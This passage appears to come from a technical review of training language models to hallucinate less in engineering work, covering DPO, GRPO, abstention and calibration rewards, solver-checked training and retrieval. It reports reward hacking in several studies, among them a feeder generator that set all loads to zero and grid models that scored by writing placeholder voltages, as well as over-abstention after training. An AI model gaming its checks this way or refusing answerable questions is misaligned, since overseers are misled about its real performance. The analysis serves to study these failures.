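Chen and colleagues rewarded their main model for precision and relevance, but not for detail. The trained model's answers still contained about 11 unsupported claims each, half as many as before training. The DPO model was almost as precise, but a judge preferred its answers much less often. Most of that gap in preference comes from the relevance reward, which had no equivalent in the DPO pairs. With precision as the only reward, GRPO did just 6 points better than DPO.

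The researchers used different language models to check claims during training and in the final test, which makes it less likely that the model only learned to pass one checker. They did not have people check the results because they considered it too expensive, at about $4 an answer.

### A judge trained on the same data

The risk is greater when the training pairs and the detector that scores the results come from the same dataset. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied DPO to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using 21,000 pairs from HaluEval. ChatGPT wrote the false answers in that dataset. On 4,500 test prompts, the hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%, according to a detector the researchers also trained on HaluEval. They acknowledge that this test is not fully independent.

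When the researchers removed the source text, the detector's F1 score on question answering, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the detector did not always depend on that evidence. They suggest that the false answers contain implausible names and numbers. A model trained on the same pairs could learn to avoid those patterns, and so pass the detector, without getting more facts right.

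The detector was hardly better than chance on biomedical claims and labelled nearly all of them as hallucinated. It might do no better on engineering text, which is also full of technical terms missing from HaluEval.

Preference tuning can depend less on a single judge by combining several, as in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026). The final test still needs a check that was not used in training, such as a comparison with reference values that engineers have taken from the standard.

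### Rewarding abstention

The methods described so far reward true answers but do not explicitly reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scoring that AA-Omniscience uses.

The training used GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If three answers are wrong and one abstains, the average is −0.75, so training makes the abstention more probable. If two answers are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is 0.25, so training makes the abstention less probable. The same reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model can answer.

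On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web pages supplied, wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. DPO on the same training questions left wrong answers at 43.7%. In its training pairs, "I don't know" ranked above a wrong answer if the model had failed the question in all 256 attempts, and otherwise a correct answer ranked above a wrong one. Collecting new pairs from the updated model and repeating DPO lowered the wrong-answer rate to 29.5% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 33.9%.

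The reward for abstaining gives the developer some control over how cautious the model becomes.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The program that marks the answers matters just as much. In the main experiment, a large language model compared each answer with the reference answer. When the researchers replaced this marker with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on nearly every question and got none right. This could happen if the rule rejected correct answers because of their wording, since abstaining would then be the best option.

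### When the model refuses too much

Abstention training can make a model too cautious even when answers are marked accurately, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also describes this risk. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the TruthRL reward to Qwen2.5-7B on general-knowledge questions. The trained model abstained on 83.0% of them, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

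Gao and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores above average in every such group, so the model abstains more often before it has learned to answer. If it comes to abstain every time, all the answers in a group score the same and provide no signal for further training.

The proposed reward depends on whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is right, correct answers earn 1 point, while wrong answers and abstentions lose 1 point. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1 point. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain reward for correct answers, which gives the model no reason to abstain.

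The table compares the two rewards on the same questions. The last two columns give the net score per 100 questions when 1 or 3 points are deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
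| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 | −110.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | −46.3 |

KARL produces more correct answers than the TruthRL reward, but also more wrong ones. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the TruthRL reward scores higher on both models. A refusal rate that seems too high for a general assistant may therefore be about right for a structural check.

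*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with groups of 16 answers, and also trains the model to judge its draft answer before giving a final one. It reports that its "hallucination proxy", the share of wrong answers that the model judged reliable, fell by 58–72%. This proxy is different from the hallucination rate. On a mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's proxy fell by two-thirds, from 45% to 15%, while wrong answers fell by less than half, from 58.8% to 32.6% of all questions.

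Rules based on the best answer in a group could work badly for engineering values, for the same reason that SLiCK can. If the model chose among a few round numbers and got one right by chance, the value would look known, and the rule would penalise the model for abstaining.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state how confident it is and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

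reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore gains by stating its confidence accurately and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, however, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than a plausible one. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would average −0.19.

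Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with supporting passages, after removing some of the passages. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

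This suits firms that use one model for several purposes, because they can hide answers below 60% confidence in a meeting summary and below 95% in a strength check. But on unfamiliar subjects, the average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is too large for a 95% threshold to be reliable. A firm would have to measure calibration on its own engineering questions before relying on such a threshold.

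### Building pairs from a standard

None of these experiments used an engineering standard, but a team could adapt their methods to one. The team would first record each value in the standard with its clause, edition, units and conditions, and have an engineer check the records against the document. It would then write questions from the records and sample perhaps ten answers to each from the model it plans to train. The model's own mistakes make good rejected answers because they are the errors training should remove. A program can compare the values in each answer with the records and recalculate any conclusions.

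For example, suppose clause 7.2 of an invented standard limited the deflection of floor beams with brittle finishes to span/300 in the 2012 edition and limits it to span/360 in the 2022 edition. The question is whether such a beam, 6 metres long, may deflect 18 mm under the 2022 edition. The chosen answer is "No. Clause 7.2 limits the deflection to span/360, which is 16.7 mm." The rejected answer is "Yes. Clause 7.2 limits the deflection to span/300, which is 20 mm." Both answers have the same length, format and tone, so the model can learn little from the pair except the facts.

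The training set also needs pairs about when to answer.

| Situation | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits a necessary input | A request for the input | A result based on an invented input |
| The question includes every input | The correct result | An unnecessary abstention |
| The model never gets the value right, and the team does not want to teach it | An abstention | A wrong value |

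If the team wants to teach the model a value it never gets right, the PretrainRL results suggest adding the next-token loss on the correct answer. This means training on new facts, so the team would also have to test for forgetting.

### How the labels go wrong

A single label for a whole answer can be wrong for some of its sentences. If a rejected answer has nine true sentences and one false one, DPO makes all ten less probable. *Mask-DPO* (2025) proposes labelling each sentence and training only on the true sentences in the chosen answer and the false ones in the rejected answer.

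Checking only an answer's conclusion misses errors that don't change it. In the earlier beam example, a wrong second moment of area could still lead to the right verdict. A program that checks only the verdict would label that answer as true, and tuning on the label would reinforce the wrong value.

A check can also be too strict. It might reject "0.0167 m" because the record gives 16.7 mm. Chaduvula and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to label any vague, incomplete or unverifiable answer as hallucinated. If an engineering team used the same instruction, an honest reply that the section property needs looking up could get that label, and training would then favour answers that state a number confidently.

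Other labels are correct only under certain conditions. Span/300 is wrong for a new floor under the invented 2022 edition, but it may be right for a building designed to the 2012 edition or for a floor without brittle finishes. A question that leaves out the edition or the finishes has no single true answer. A later amendment can also make a correct label false.

Random labelling errors do limited damage because the true answer is still preferred in most comparisons. Errors concentrated in one clause are worse because they consistently teach the model the wrong value, and they are also easy to miss. If 50 of 10,000 pairs come from one incorrectly recorded clause, a random check of 100 pairs will miss all of them about 60% of the time. The engineer should therefore check at least one pair from every clause.

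## Training a model to respect physical limits

Standards and reference tables do not contain every answer an engineer needs. No document lists the voltages of a particular grid under tomorrow's load, but a solver can calculate them and can also check a language model's figures. In training, a solver can generate correct answers for supervised fine-tuning or score the model's own answers for reinforcement learning, and neither use depends on whether a human rater finds an answer convincing.

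### How GRPO turns scores into training

GRPO turns each answer's score into an advantage by comparing it with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose an answer earns 0.5 points for following the required format, plus the share of physical checks it passes. Four correctly formatted answers pass 60%, 60%, 40% and none of the checks. Their average score is 0.9, and the standard deviation is √((0.2² + 0.2² + 0² + 0.4²)/4) = 0.245.

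| Checks passed | Score | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.1 | +0.2 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 1.1 | +0.2 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.63 |

Training makes the two best answers more probable and the worst one less probable. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) and some software divide by 3 instead of 4 when calculating the standard deviation, which would give 0.71, 0.71, 0 and −1.41.

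Every token in an answer shares the answer's advantage, A. For each token, training adjusts the model to increase the smaller of ρA and ρ′A, where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and ρ′ is the same ratio confined to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token in a good answer has become 20% more probable, a further increase brings no gain, so one lucky group cannot change the model much. As in RLHF, a penalty also discourages drift from a reference model. PPO needs a second network to predict the score, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

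An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in the group, so the two best answers above have a positive advantage even though each fails 40% of the checks. If all four answers had the same score, the model would learn nothing from them. In a training run on physics problems in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026), all answers had the same score in 29.9% of groups when the reward depended only on the final answer. Adding about seven smaller checks per answer cut the share to 9.3%.

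Dividing by the standard deviation hides how large the differences are. Scores of 1.10, 1.10, 1.09 and 1.07 produce the same four advantages as the scores in the table, so a trivial difference can have as much influence as a serious one.

A reward for the final number can also encourage wrong physics. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) rewards any answer within 5% of a simulator's value. One problem depends on the coupled motion of a block and a wedge, but a model can treat them as a single body and still earn the reward.

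### Solving a power grid without tools

Optimal power flow means choosing generator outputs and voltages that meet a grid's demand at the lowest cost, within the limits of its equipment. Power must also balance at every bus. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProOPF*, give the equation for active power at bus i as

P_G − P_D = V_i × Σ V_j × (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij)

P_G and P_D are the generation and demand at the bus, V_i and V_j are voltage magnitudes, and θ_ij is the phase angle difference between buses i and j. G_ij and B_ij describe the connection between those buses, and the sum covers every bus j. The left side is the surplus power at the bus, and the right side is the power flowing out through its lines. A similar equation applies to reactive power.

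A voltage limit applies to one bus at a time. The balance equations are harder to satisfy because changing the voltage or angle at one bus upsets the balance at all its neighbours.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to solve this problem without tools. Each prompt described a grid of 14, 30 or 118 buses as structured text. The model had to reply with the generator outputs and the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. A program then ran three kinds of check.

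| Check | Condition | Checks on the 14-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Power balance | Active and reactive mismatch at a bus, combined as √(ΔP² + ΔQ²), within a tolerance | 14 |
| Voltage | Magnitude at a bus within its limits | 14 |
| Generator | Active power within the generator's limits | 5 |

The main score is the share of all these checks that the answers pass. It doesn't cover overloaded lines, so an answer could pass every check and still describe an unsafe grid.

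The researchers fine-tuned three general models on the solver's solutions. They trained two reasoning models with GRPO, using the same reward as in the four-answer example above. Because they tried the two methods on different models, the experiment does not show which works better.

After SFT, the models followed the format more often and their numbers came closer to the solver's, but they still passed only about 55–60% of the checks because they almost never balanced the power. On unaltered grids of 14 and 30 buses, they met at least 99.9% of generator limits and 98.4% of voltage limits, both before and after training.

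| Model | Training | Buses in grid | Buses balanced before | After | After, with one line disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT | 14 | 1.19% | 1.41% | 0.43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT | 30 | 0.13% | 2.51% | 0.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 14 | 1.00% | 0.61% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 30 | 0.22% | 2.35% | 0.77% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 14 | 2.77% | 1.92% | 0.61% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 30 | 0.24% | 4.22% | 2.98% |
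| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 14 | 7.50% | 6.25% | 3.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 30 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 9.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | GRPO | 14 | 3.94% | 1.37% | 0.83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | GRPO | 30 | 10.6% | 24.6% | 17.8% |

On the 14-bus grid, an answer that meets every voltage and generator limit but fails to balance power at any bus passes 19 of 33 checks, or 57.6%. The models scored almost exactly that. A model can reach this score by writing a voltage of 1.00 per unit at every bus and a moderate output for each generator.

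Predicted values can be close to the solution and still violate power balance, because power flow depends on small differences in voltage angle. On a line with a susceptance of 10 per unit, a one-degree error in the angle difference changes the flow by about 0.17 per unit, or 17 MW on the usual 100 MVA base. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss does not measure the resulting power mismatch at each bus.

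SFT may have taught the models more than the table suggests, because the table covers prompts with solved examples and the models were trained on prompts without them. Without examples, the tuned Llama model passed 63.8% of checks on the 14-bus grid and Qwen2.5-32B passed 64.7%. To score that high, each model must have balanced at least 15% of the buses, even if it met every easy limit. Bernier and colleagues give no matching scores for the untuned models, so it is unclear how much training contributed to this result.

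The scores also leave out answers that the program could not read. On the 30-bus grid with examples, this excluded more than half of the tuned Llama model's answers. On the 118-bus grid, the model produced no readable answers. The models are small or old by current standards, and today's leading models would probably balance more buses.

### How an averaged reward pays for the easy constraints

GRPO more than doubled the share of balanced buses in one case, reduced it in two and barely changed it in another. The reward may partly explain these mixed results. On the 14-bus grid, an answer that balances no buses can score 0.5 + 19/33 = 1.08 out of 1.5, and balancing one bus adds only 0.03.

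This matters less if every answer in the group passes the easy checks, because those points cancel out. But one unreadable answer, which scores 0, can hide another answer's progress.

| Group of four answers | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One balances a bus, three balance none | 1.11, 1.08, 1.08, 1.08 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One balances a bus, two balance none, one is unreadable | 1.11, 1.08, 1.08, 0 | 0.62, 0.56, 0.56, −1.73 |

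In the second group, training reinforces answers that ignore the balance equations nearly as strongly as answers that satisfy one of them, so the model mostly learns to write readable answers.

The check is also coarse. A bus that narrowly misses the tolerance scores the same as one with a mismatch of 50 MW, so the model gets no credit for getting closer. This may be one reason GRPO did better on the 30-bus grid. Before training, the Llama-based model balanced about three buses per answer there but only about one bus in every two answers on the 14-bus grid, so GRPO had fewer differences in score to learn from on the smaller grid. However, the Qwen-based model started from a similar level on the 30-bus grid and hardly improved.

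Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose calculating a separate advantage for each part of the reward and then adding the advantages together. If format, easy limits and power balance each count as one part, the answer that balances a bus in the group with the unreadable answer would get five times the advantage of the other two readable answers, instead of 1.1 times. Nobody appears to have tried this on power flow.

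Giving the hard constraint more weight is less reliable. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier than solving the problems correctly. Both GRPO and their own method quickly maximised the reward for staying within the limit, while accuracy fell at first. Halving the weight on that reward made little difference to how often the model exceeded the limit.

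Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With separate advantages, accuracy on a hard competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. For a grid, the equivalent would be to reward meeting voltage limits only when power balances. But a model that balances power at 4% of buses would almost never earn that reward, so the developer would also need a reward that grows steadily as the mismatch shrinks.

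*Rethinking Scientific Modeling* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded reward for programs that model buildings in OpenSees, an open-source structural solver. Part of the reward depends on the building's fundamental period, the time it takes to sway back and forth once. A program scores 1.0 on this part if its period is within 10% of the reference, 0.9 within 20%, 0.8 within 40%, and 0.7 for any larger error. With full marks for format and for using the required functions, a program that runs but has a period off by more than 40% scores 0.79 overall, compared with 1.00 for one within 10%.

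After SFT and GRPO, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B met the strict standard in at least one of five attempts on 74.5% of tasks, up from 0.5%. That standard is supposed to require both passing the period test and complying with engineering rules, yet the reported rate for the period test alone is lower, at 72.8%. This is impossible if both figures define the period test the same way. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the two training stages, and the reference periods in the test come from empirical formulas, not from a solver.

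### Which storey deforms most

The form of the answer matters in SFT as well. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OraclePhys*, tested this by giving a model the same descriptions of steel frames with different kinds of label. When a frame sways under a sideways load, the drift ratio of each storey is

(movement of its top − movement of its bottom) / storey height

If a 4-metre storey moves 18 mm at the bottom and 30 mm at the top, its drift ratio is 12/4,000, or 0.3%. The storey with the largest ratio governs the design. OpenSees calculated the correct answers.

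The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on about 3,800 frames of three or four storeys, then tested it on frames of five or six. The inputs were byte-for-byte identical except for the question and answer at the end. The table shows how often each trained model identified the storey with the largest drift ratio. Random guessing would be right 18% of the time.

| Training label | Asked to rank the storeys | Same, with two worked examples | Asked in the form it was trained on |
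|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking of storeys | 86% | 74% | 89% |
| Name of the most-deforming storey | 85% | 75% | 88% |
| Drift of every storey | 52% | 64% | 89% |
| Drift of one chosen storey | 56% | 56% | – |
| Largest drift, without its location | 56% | 50% | – |
| Pass or fail against a drift limit | 15% | 32% | – |
| Ranking in random order | 24% | 37% | – |
| No training | 25% | 30% | – |

Training on full rankings raised the score from 25% to 86%, and training on the governing storey alone worked just as well. The model trained on pass/fail labels scored below the untrained model when asked to rank storeys, probably because it had never seen that format. Two worked examples only brought it level with the untrained model.

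In one test frame, storey 3 had the lightest columns but was braced. Storey 5 had no braces and deformed most. The model trained on rankings put all five storeys in the right order. The untrained model and the one trained on the largest drift both chose storey 3, apparently because of its columns. The pass/fail model listed the storeys in numerical order.

The pass/fail model did learn to give verdicts, with 79% accuracy on new frames. On frames the researchers had strengthened, its accuracy was 98%, but its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to frames that pass and frames that fail, was 50%. A model can get those two figures by giving the same verdict every time. A firm that trained a model on past approvals and rejections could likewise end up with a checker that rarely disagrees with the usual outcome.

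After training on labels that gave every storey's drift, the model could find the right storey, but only if the question asked for drifts. Its predicted drifts had a median error of 29%. They were good enough to compare storeys but far too inaccurate to check a drift limit.

### SFT and GRPO with matched settings

Li and colleagues also compared SFT and GRPO directly. Starting from the model trained on rankings, they trained further on harder frames with irregular columns, braces and damage. For SFT, the solver supplied the rankings. For GRPO, it scored 16 sampled rankings per frame with

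reward = 0.6 × (ρ + 1)/2 + 0.4 × T

where ρ here is the rank correlation with the correct order, from −1 to 1, and T is 1 if the first storey is right and 0 otherwise. An unreadable answer scored −0.5.

With each method's usual settings, SFT raised accuracy on 1,800 new questions from 62.2% to 71.6%, while GRPO reached only 62.9%. But SFT had used a learning rate 100 times as high, more training steps and two passes through the data. The researchers therefore repeated both methods with the same number of steps and the same prompts at several learning rates.

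| Learning rate | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| 0.00001 | 66.6% | 64.0% |
| 0.00003 | 67.2% | 57.1% |
| 0.0001 | 66.2% | 43.4% |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, the gap shrank from 8.7 points to 2.6. GRPO's small gain at that rate was not statistically significant. GRPO also reduced accuracy on the original, easier frames from 88.7% to 72.0%, while SFT kept it at 88.0%. At higher rates, GRPO did serious damage. Each matched result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not try a stronger drift penalty or other measures that might have stabilised GRPO. The match is also imperfect because GRPO used 16 scored answers for every one that SFT used.

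In the run with GRPO's usual settings, the reward rose from 0.80 to 0.93 but accuracy on new frames barely changed, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was working.

A simple alternative, training the model on the best of its own answers, worked almost as well as training it on the solver's. The model wrote 50 rankings for each frame, the solver scored them, and accuracy reached 71.0% after SFT on the best ones. This method could suit engineering tasks where a program can check an answer but cannot easily produce one.

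The task is much simpler than real design. The frames are two-dimensional and linear, so doubling the load doubles every drift and leaves the ranking unchanged. In a real frame, steel can yield in one storey and change the ranking. The descriptions all follow one template, although the model did nearly as well when the researchers reworded them. A model trained on frames scored no better than chance on a similar problem about heat flow, so it had not learned a general way to reason about physics.

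Even so, training helped an 8-billion-parameter model outperform a much larger one on the task it was trained for. The final version found the right storey in 73% of the harder frames, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the task and no tools. A 30-line formula that divides the force on each storey by a rough estimate of that storey's stiffness got 45%.

### Designing a feeder with SFT, DPO and GRPO

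A feeder is the part of a distribution grid that carries power from a substation to customers. Utilities rarely publish data on real feeders for security reasons, so researchers often need synthetic examples. In *A Physics-guided Fine-tuned LLM-based Framework...*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to generate a feeder from a description, such as a rural grid with a given number of loads and generators.

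SFT used 2,000 feeders that a program had built and a solver had checked. GRPO then used 200 new descriptions, with four attempts at each. The reward has a gate. A program checks the format, the basic electrical rules and whether all buses are connected, then runs a power-flow calculation. If a feeder fails a step, the checks stop and it keeps only the points earned so far. A feeder that passes them all can earn

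reward = w₁ × structure + w₂ × (voltage quality × match to the request) − penalty for cheating

Because the formula multiplies voltage quality by the match to the request, a feeder with poor voltages earns little for having the right layout.

The cheating penalty proved necessary. Without it, the model set every load to zero. This made the grid useless but earned a high score, because a grid with no load has no losses.

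| Measure | What the rate is a share of | SFT | SFT and DPO | SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | All outputs | 99.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Power-flow calculation converges | Valid outputs | 95.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Voltage within limits | Buses, averaged over converged feeders | 82.5% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| All generators within limits | Converged feeders | 83.0% | 84.0% | 95.7% |
| All lines within limits | Converged feeders | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
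| Every constraint met | All outputs | 71.0% | 87.9% | 89.5% |

Without training, the model met every constraint in 17.9% of outputs when the prompt included examples, and in none when it did not.

The DPO column contradicts the definitions. If 98.5% of outputs are valid, 98.5% of those converge and 84.0% of those meet the generator limits, at most 0.985 × 0.985 × 0.840 = 81.5% of outputs can meet every constraint, but the reported figure is 87.9%. Depending on which number is wrong, GRPO's lead over DPO could be 1.6 points or at least 8. If there were 200 test feeders, a 1.6-point lead would be about three feeders, which could easily be chance.

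### Can relative preferences enforce an absolute limit?

Zhou and colleagues argue that DPO cannot enforce absolute physical limits because it learns from relative preferences, which only rank one answer above another. If a generator's limit is 5 MW and a pair contains outputs of 6 MW and 9 MW, training favours 6 MW, which still exceeds the limit.

But GRPO also scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If four attempts give 6, 7, 8 and 9 MW, all above the limit, and the reward falls as the violation grows, GRPO makes 6 MW more probable. If the reward is pass or fail, all four get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Adding the same number of points to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO has no fixed score that counts as good enough.

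Either method can teach a model an absolute limit through the labels. For example, a solver can build DPO pairs in which the chosen answer is within the limit, at 4.9 MW, and the rejected one exceeds it, at 5.1 MW. Although each pair is only a comparison, enough of them would teach the model where the limit is.

The results do not support the argument well either. DPO raised the share of feeders that met every constraint by 16.9 points, and GRPO by 18.5. The strongest evidence for GRPO is the rate for generator limits, but that rate is in the column with the contradiction. The description of the reward also does not mention generator limits, so if the figures are right, GRPO must have improved compliance with them indirectly.

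GRPO may still have an advantage because it scores new attempts throughout training, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. In the TruthRL experiments, collecting new pairs from the updated model made DPO much more effective for a few rounds. Zhou and colleagues do not say how they made their DPO pairs or chose the settings. The matched tests on steel frames showed that settings alone can create most of the gap between two methods. A fair test would build the DPO pairs from the same attempts and solver scores that GRPO uses.

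Neither method guaranteed that feeders would stay within the limits. After GRPO, 10.5% of the feeders still broke at least one constraint, so a firm would have to run the solver on every feeder before using it.

### Choosing what the model has to supply

The models balanced few buses in the power-flow study, but nearly all the feeders in the other grid study had a power-flow solution. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A feeder's designer can leave plenty of margin by choosing short lines and modest loads, and the solver then finds voltages that balance. In the power-flow study, the model had to supply those voltages itself, which requires almost every digit to be right.

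The steel frame results fit the same pattern. SFT on numerical labels taught the model to compare storeys, but its values still had a typical error of 29%. Training on solver results therefore seems to suit questions that tolerate approximation, such as which storey is weakest or which layout has enough margin, but it is a poor way to produce numbers that must satisfy an equation.

Where training suits the task, the label should include the information the engineer needs. For a beam check, the label should give the deflection, the limit and the governing load case, not just "pass". The reward should score each hard constraint separately, and the developer should look for useless designs that would score well, such as a grid with no load or a beam so heavy that it passes any check. Test results should give the pass rate for each constraint and the share of answers that meet all of them. In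 the power-flow study, an average of 58% looked like partial success, although the models had made little progress on solving the equations.

None of the three studies gave credit for abstaining. In the power-flow study, a model that said it could not solve the grid would score 0 because its reply would not be in the required format, while a full set of invented voltages that balanced no bus could score 1.08. The reward therefore trained the models to hallucinate a solution whenever they could not find one.

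A developer could instead give 1 point for an answer that passes every check, 0 for an abstention in a set format, and −3 for an answer that fails any check, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 75% confidence. The models in this study would soon learn to abstain on every grid, which would be the correct response, since the GRPO-trained ones balanced fewer than 7% of buses even on the smallest grid.

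## Retrieval, verified data and solvers compared with fine-tuning

A team that uses a solver in training can also run it whenever an engineer asks a question, so the model doesn't have to produce the voltages itself. With retrieval, software finds the relevant clause of a standard and places it in the prompt, and the model answers from that text instead of from memory. Neither approach changes the model's parameters, so when a new edition of the standard comes out, the team only has to replace a file. An engineer can also open the cited clause and check the answer against it.

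However, the search can return the wrong clause, and the model can misread the right one. If the search finds the right clause for 90% of questions and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, about 86% of answers will be correct and based on the right clause (0.90 × 0.95). For the other questions, the risk of a wrong answer depends largely on whether the model abstains or answers from memory.

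### How the search works

*Chat3GPP* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system for mobile network standards. The system splits the specifications into passages of about 1,250 characters and labels each with the headings above it. It runs two searches for every question. A keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the question. An embedding search converts the question and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match "sag" with "deflection". The system merges the two rankings, uses a second model to reorder the results, and puts the best five passages into the prompt.

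Keyword search gives rare words more weight, which suits standards because they use exact technical terms. One common formula for the weight is ln(N/(n + 1)), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a code with 10,000 passages, a word found in 7,999 of them has a weight of 0.2, and a word found in nine has a weight of 6.9.

Old and new editions are harder to separate because the 2012 and 2022 versions of a clause may share almost every word, in which case both searches will rank them about equally. The team therefore has to store the edition with each passage and filter by it. Even then, the model may not use the right value. *FineTuneBench* (2024) notes that models do not reliably follow supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining.

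### Giving GPT-5.4 the right network data

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the best case for retrieval, in which the right data is always in the prompt. They gave GPT-5.4 verified connection data for the 40 topology questions in PS-HalluBench. Accuracy rose from 70% to 97.5%, and the median response time fell from 10.4 to 2.5 seconds.

Nearly all of the gain came from the 30 questions that required knowledge of a standard IEEE test system. Accuracy on these rose from 63.3% to 96.7%. On the other ten, which already listed the connections, correct answers rose from nine to ten. The one remaining error was on a question about a standard system, so the model got the connections wrong even though it had been given the data.

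The experiment had no search step, so a real retrieval system would probably score lower. It also didn't include a fine-tuned model for comparison. Fine-tuning might teach a model the standard test systems, which are fixed, but a utility's network changes whenever an operator opens a switch.

### Retrieval over telecom standards

Chat3GPP includes a search step. Huang and colleagues used it with Llama 3 8B, which had no telecom training, and compared it with Llama-3-8B-Tele-it, a fine-tuned version from the Tele-LLMs series. Chat3GPP scored 78.7% on 1,514 multiple-choice questions, compared with 55.2% for the fine-tuned model. On about 58,600 open-ended questions, the scores were 54.3% and 27.3%.

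The comparison is useful because both models come from the Llama 3 8B family and answered the same questions. However, the researchers did not test the untuned model without retrieval, so the results do not show how much retrieval added or whether fine-tuning helped at all. They also did not test the fine-tuned model with retrieval. Their table lists a score of 67.1% for TelecomGPT, another fine-tuned model, but on a different set of questions, so it is not a fair comparison.

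Even with retrieval, the model failed nearly half of the open-ended questions. One possible reason is that the developers removed all tables, figures and annexes from the specifications, so the search could not find a value that appeared only in a table. TSpec-LLM, a dataset described in *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025), covers the 3GPP documents from Release 8 to Release 19 and keeps the tables. Keeping tables also matters in structural engineering, where they contain section properties and many limits.

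Chat3GPP's multiple-choice prompt included an instruction to answer "Insufficient context to answer" when the passages did not contain the answer. The paper does not count these replies separately, so the 21.3% of questions without a correct answer could include both abstentions and hallucinations.

The models are also old. Qwen3.5-27B, the starting point for TelecomGPT-R1, scored 81.3% on the full multiple-choice benchmark without telecom training or retrieval. Retrieval may add less to a model that already answers most of the questions correctly.

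### Fine-tuning, retrieval and both on the same questions

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) offers the clearest comparison, though it does not cover engineering. The researchers tested three models with 7 billion parameters on 910 multiple-choice questions about events that happened after the models' training. They used the same Wikipedia articles for retrieval and for fine-tuning, which they did by continued pretraining. In one version of the fine-tuning, they added ten reworded copies of each passage.

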